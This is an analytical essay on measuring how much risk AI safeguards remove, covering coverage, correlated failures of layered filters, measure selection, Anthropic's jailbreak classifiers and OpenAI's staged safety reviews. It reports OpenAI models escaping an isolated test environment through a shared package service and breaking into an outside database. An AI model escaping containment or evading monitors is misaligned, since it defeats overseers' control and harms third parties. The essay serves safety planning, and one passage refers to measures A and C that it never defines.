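Deciding to use a safeguard doesn't put it everywhere. Coverage is the share of a developer's risk that comes from models, products and internal uses where the measure applies and staff keep it on. It takes the place of uptake:

*share of the developer's risk removed = coverage × effectiveness*

Here is a hypothetical developer with a filter that blocks dangerous actions:

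| Use | Share of the developer's risk | Share of that risk the filter covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public products | 45% | 100% |
| Staff using AI agents in their work | 35% | 60% |
| Research on unreleased models | 20% | 0% |

Coverage is 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.66. If the filter's effectiveness is 0.8, it removes 53% of the risk.

Internal use is the easiest part to overlook. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. As Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out, the public had no access to either version, so safeguards on public products did not cover that risk. Researchers also often test models without their usual guardrails. Formal policies can have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance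 Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law, applies to released models but only in some cases to models used internally.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

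Staff can also reduce coverage by switching a safeguard off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that users of OpenAI's coding agent switch to a mode with no enforced limits when it frequently asks for approval. They add that most internal use of the desktop version now runs with an automatic reviewer that interrupts far less often. A milder safeguard can therefore remove more risk if staff leave it on. A safeguard with 0.9 effectiveness that covers 40% of the risk removes 36%, while one with 0.7 effectiveness that covers 90% removes 63%.

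The 60% in the table has to be a share of risk rather than of working hours. Staff are probably most tempted to switch off a filter during long tasks with broad access, which are riskier than average. If the hours with the filter on account for 30% of the risk from staff use, the developer's coverage falls from 0.66 to about 0.56.

### How layers combine

Developers usually use several measures against the same danger, and residual risk is what gets through all of them. Suppose two filters each stop 80% of attacks. If they are independent, the second also stops 80% of the attacks that the first one misses:

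*residual risk = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04*

If two filters each stop 80% of attacks and miss attacks independently of each other, together they stop 96%. But if both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 20% still get through. Adding the two effects would give 160%, which is impossible.

Most real pairs are somewhere in between. If each measure misses a share *m* of the attacks, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

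*residual risk = m² + r × m × (1 − m)*

If the two filters' failures have a correlation of 0.25, the residual risk is 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.08, twice what it would be if they failed independently.

The marginal value of a second measure depends on what the first one leaves:

*marginal value = share the first misses × share of those that the second stops*

If two independent filters would each stop 80% of attacks when used alone, adding the second to the first stops only another 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. If they cost the same, the second provides a fifth as much protection per dollar. Likewise, if C already worked, only 5% of the risk would remain, so A would remove 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% of the original risk instead of 30%.

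Safeguards often fail together because they depend on the same thing. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's own documents, the company had tried to isolate the agents in the July incident from each other and from the internet, but they got around both barriers through a single internal service for software packages. Multiplying the two barriers' failure rates would have badly underestimated the risk. After another research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

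Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its parts and the way they connect. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method works less well for AI, partly because an AI system can discover new ways to fail. Human attackers adapt too. Two filters may look independent on last year's attacks, but an attacker who knows about both will search for cases that both miss. Assuming some positive correlation is therefore safer, even when a test finds none.

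### Choosing a set of measures

Because measures overlap, the best single measures can make a poor set. Suppose a developer tries three measures on the same 100 attacks:

| Measure | Attacks stopped alone | Extra attacks stopped after the request filter |
|---|---|---|
| Request filter | 70 | – |
| Answer filter | 65 | 5 |
| Account checks | 40 | 25 |

A developer that buys the top two on the list stops 75 attacks. The request filter and the account checks stop 95.

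A greedy procedure avoids this mistake by rescoring the candidates after each choice:

1. Start with the measures that the law or the company's own rules require.
2. For each remaining measure, estimate how much extra risk it would remove given those already chosen, and divide by its cost. The cost should include harmless requests refused and staff time.
3. Add the measure with the highest result.
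4. Rescore the others and repeat until the next measure isn't worth its cost or the budget runs out.
5. Try removing or replacing each optional measure, because a later choice may have made an earlier one redundant.

Choosing measures one at a time by how many more attacks each would stop can still miss the best set. Suppose Y stops 50 of the 100 attacks, Z stops the other 50, and X stops 30 of Y's and 30 of Z's. The developer picks X first because it stops 60. Adding either Y or Z then stops only 20 more, for a total of 80, although Y and Z together would stop all 100. If the developer has chosen X and Y, replacing X with Z in the last step gives the better pair, which is why that step is worth doing.

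If all measures cost the same and none becomes more valuable when another is added, two greedy choices remove at least three-quarters as much risk as the best possible pair. Call the risk removed by the best pair *O*. At least one member of that pair must remove at least half of *O* by itself, so the first greedy choice does too. Adding the best pair to this choice would bring the total to at least *O*, so one member of the pair must close at least half of the remaining gap. The second greedy choice closes at least as much, bringing the total to at least three-quarters of *O*. For longer lists, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about 63% of the risk removed by the best list of the same length.

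That guarantee no longer holds when measures depend on each other. An alarm and a stop button are each useless alone, because staff must both know when to stop the model and be able to stop it. A greedy procedure therefore scores both at zero and selects neither. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Even instant detection would have saved at most 15 minutes. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, which makes fast detection much more valuable. The developer should score such measures as one package.

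Ten candidate measures form only 1,024 possible sets, so a computer can check all of them. Estimating the overlaps between measures is harder. A developer can get much of this information from tests it already runs if it records which attacks each measure stops, not just how many.

### Anthropic's classifiers against misuse

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of one set of safety layers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes AI models that check requests to a chatbot and its answers, and block those that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field.

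Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype on a sample of attacks from a programme that paid outsiders to find weaknesses:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Share of remaining attacks stopped by the new layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
| Safety training | 14% | 13% |
| Safety training and a request classifier | 2% | 86% |
| All of these and an answer classifier | 0.5% | 75% |

The answer classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that reached it, but lowered the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the request classifier. The answer classifier would probably have lowered the rate more if Anthropic had added it first. Without a result for the answer classifier alone, we can't calculate how many attacks both classifiers would have stopped.

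The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. In Anthropic's tests on questions about chemical weapons, an improved version cut successful attacks from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Dividing the reduction by the starting rate gives an effectiveness of at least (86 − 5) ÷ 86 = 94%. The prototype's classifiers achieved 96%, although safety training alone let through 14% of attacks in that test, compared with 86% in this one. The two tests used very different attacks, so their success rates aren't comparable, and a developer should be careful about using either rate to estimate risk.

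*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares that kind of system with three successors. It defines a serious vulnerability as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
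| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The third system does at least slightly better than the first two on cost, vulnerabilities and refusals, so a developer can reject those two without deciding how much each column matters. To choose between the third and fourth, the developer has to judge whether cutting the running cost to an eighth is worth refusing another 140 requests per million.

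The fourth system's lower vulnerability rate is weak evidence that it is safer. If it were only as good as the third, testers would still have about a 48% chance of finding no more than one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even if it were as weak as the first, the chance would be about 12%. The saving in compute is much better established. Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for either the third or the fourth system, but experts outside the programme found some for the third, using automated tools and substantial effort.

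A probe is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. It adds almost no computation because the model produces that activity anyway. Combining a probe with a small classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe's predictions being less correlated with the classifier's, which is consistent with the formula for layers. But the probe was also more accurate than the weaker of the two classifiers, so the lower correlation may not fully explain the improvement.

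It also matters how a developer connects two layers. Suppose each of two independent classifiers catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests:

| Rule | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either one flags the request | 96% | 2% |
| Block only if both flag it | 64% | 0.01% |

In the third and fourth systems, the first stage selects what the second stage checks, so an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. This saves money and avoids refusals, but the overall miss rate is no longer the product of the two stages' miss rates. Anthropic compensates by setting a very low threshold for flagging traffic in the first stage. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the final decision uses both scores.

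These classifiers cover only some kinds of weapons, and Sharma and colleagues tested theirs only in a chatbot. Suppose such weapons account for 20% of a developer's catastrophic risk, and 90% of that risk comes through products that use the classifiers. Even if the classifiers are 94% effective, they remove only about 17% of the developer's total catastrophic risk (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.94).

The 94% is also a share of attacks, not of harm. Attackers can try again, which makes the figure too optimistic, but a complex weapon takes many steps, and failing at one may stop the whole project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by giving an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker had a universal jailbreak, the steps would not be independent, because the same strategy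 would work at nearly every one.

### Requirements that no score can override

The greedy procedure starts with the required measures because a developer can't swap them for measures with higher scores. Some requirements are legal, such as the reporting duties in the new state laws. A developer has to file a required report even if it removes almost no risk, and should score its other options assuming it will file the report.

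Other requirements limit the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary risk management as a process in which an organisation sets its criteria in advance and keeps reducing the risk until it meets them. Its example of a safety goal is that no single failure shall cause loss of life. AI companies have adopted rules of this type. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use such policies to hold companies accountable.

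A limit can lead to a different choice from expected value. Suppose a company must choose one of three safety packages, and would lose $20 billion in a disaster:

| Package | Yearly chance of disaster | Yearly cost of package | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.40% | $10 million | $90 million |
| Medium | 0.12% | $40 million | $64 million |
| Heavy | 0.08% | $90 million | $106 million |

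The medium package has the lowest expected cost to the company. If the limit is a 0.1% chance of disaster a year, only the heavy package is acceptable.

Part of this conflict comes from counting only the company's losses. The heavy package costs $50 million more than the medium one and lowers the chance of disaster by 0.04 percentage points, so it is worth buying if a disaster would cost more than $125 billion. A disaster that killed a million people would cost society far more than that, so an expected-value calculation that included everybody's losses would also favour the heavy package.

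A limit on risk also helps because the people estimating the risk often want to release the model, and with enough uncertain inputs they can usually find a calculation that supports doing so. A limit set beforehand is harder to argue away, and outsiders can more easily check whether the company kept to it. It also allows the company to conclude that it shouldn't release the model, because a ranking always puts some set of safeguards first, even if every available set leaves far too much risk.

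Limits are crude, however. A package with a 0.101% risk fails and one with 0.099% passes, although nobody can measure the difference. A company may also stop adding measures once it passes, even when another cheap one would do a lot of good. It is sensible to reject every package that breaks a requirement and then choose among the rest by expected value, counting harm to outsiders. Since the estimates are uncertain, the company should compare the limit with the high end of its estimated risk range. If the heavy package's risk could plausibly be 0.3%, an estimate of 0.08% doesn't show that it is safe enough.

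### How OpenAI reviews its models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a process based on requirements of this kind. A model goes through three stages, and both the model and its safeguards need a safety review before it can move to the next:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
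| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment enough to rely on it during research, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Employees who use a model internally can give it access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. An isolated environment that worked well during research covers none of those uses, so the developer has to recalculate coverage and residual risk at each stage.

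The reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. This is better than approving safeguards one at a time because the remaining risk depends on the combination, but deciding what is "sufficient" still takes judgement. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* likewise forbids releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. For the most dangerous level of ability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

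Under that framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A requirement that the leaders can interpret is weaker than one an outsider enforces, especially since OpenAI and three other developers have already weakened earlier pledges to pause.

Still, the requirements have slowed OpenAI's work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

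The company is trying to support these decisions with safety cases. A developer can use a ranking to decide which safeguard to add next, but a safety case has to justify accepting the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as a goal.

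*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to have an approved safety case. Only six weeks earlier, OpenAI had described full safety cases as an aspiration, so many of these are probably much less rigorous than the name suggests. Still, the rule prevents researchers from using a job's high expected value to justify running it without approval.
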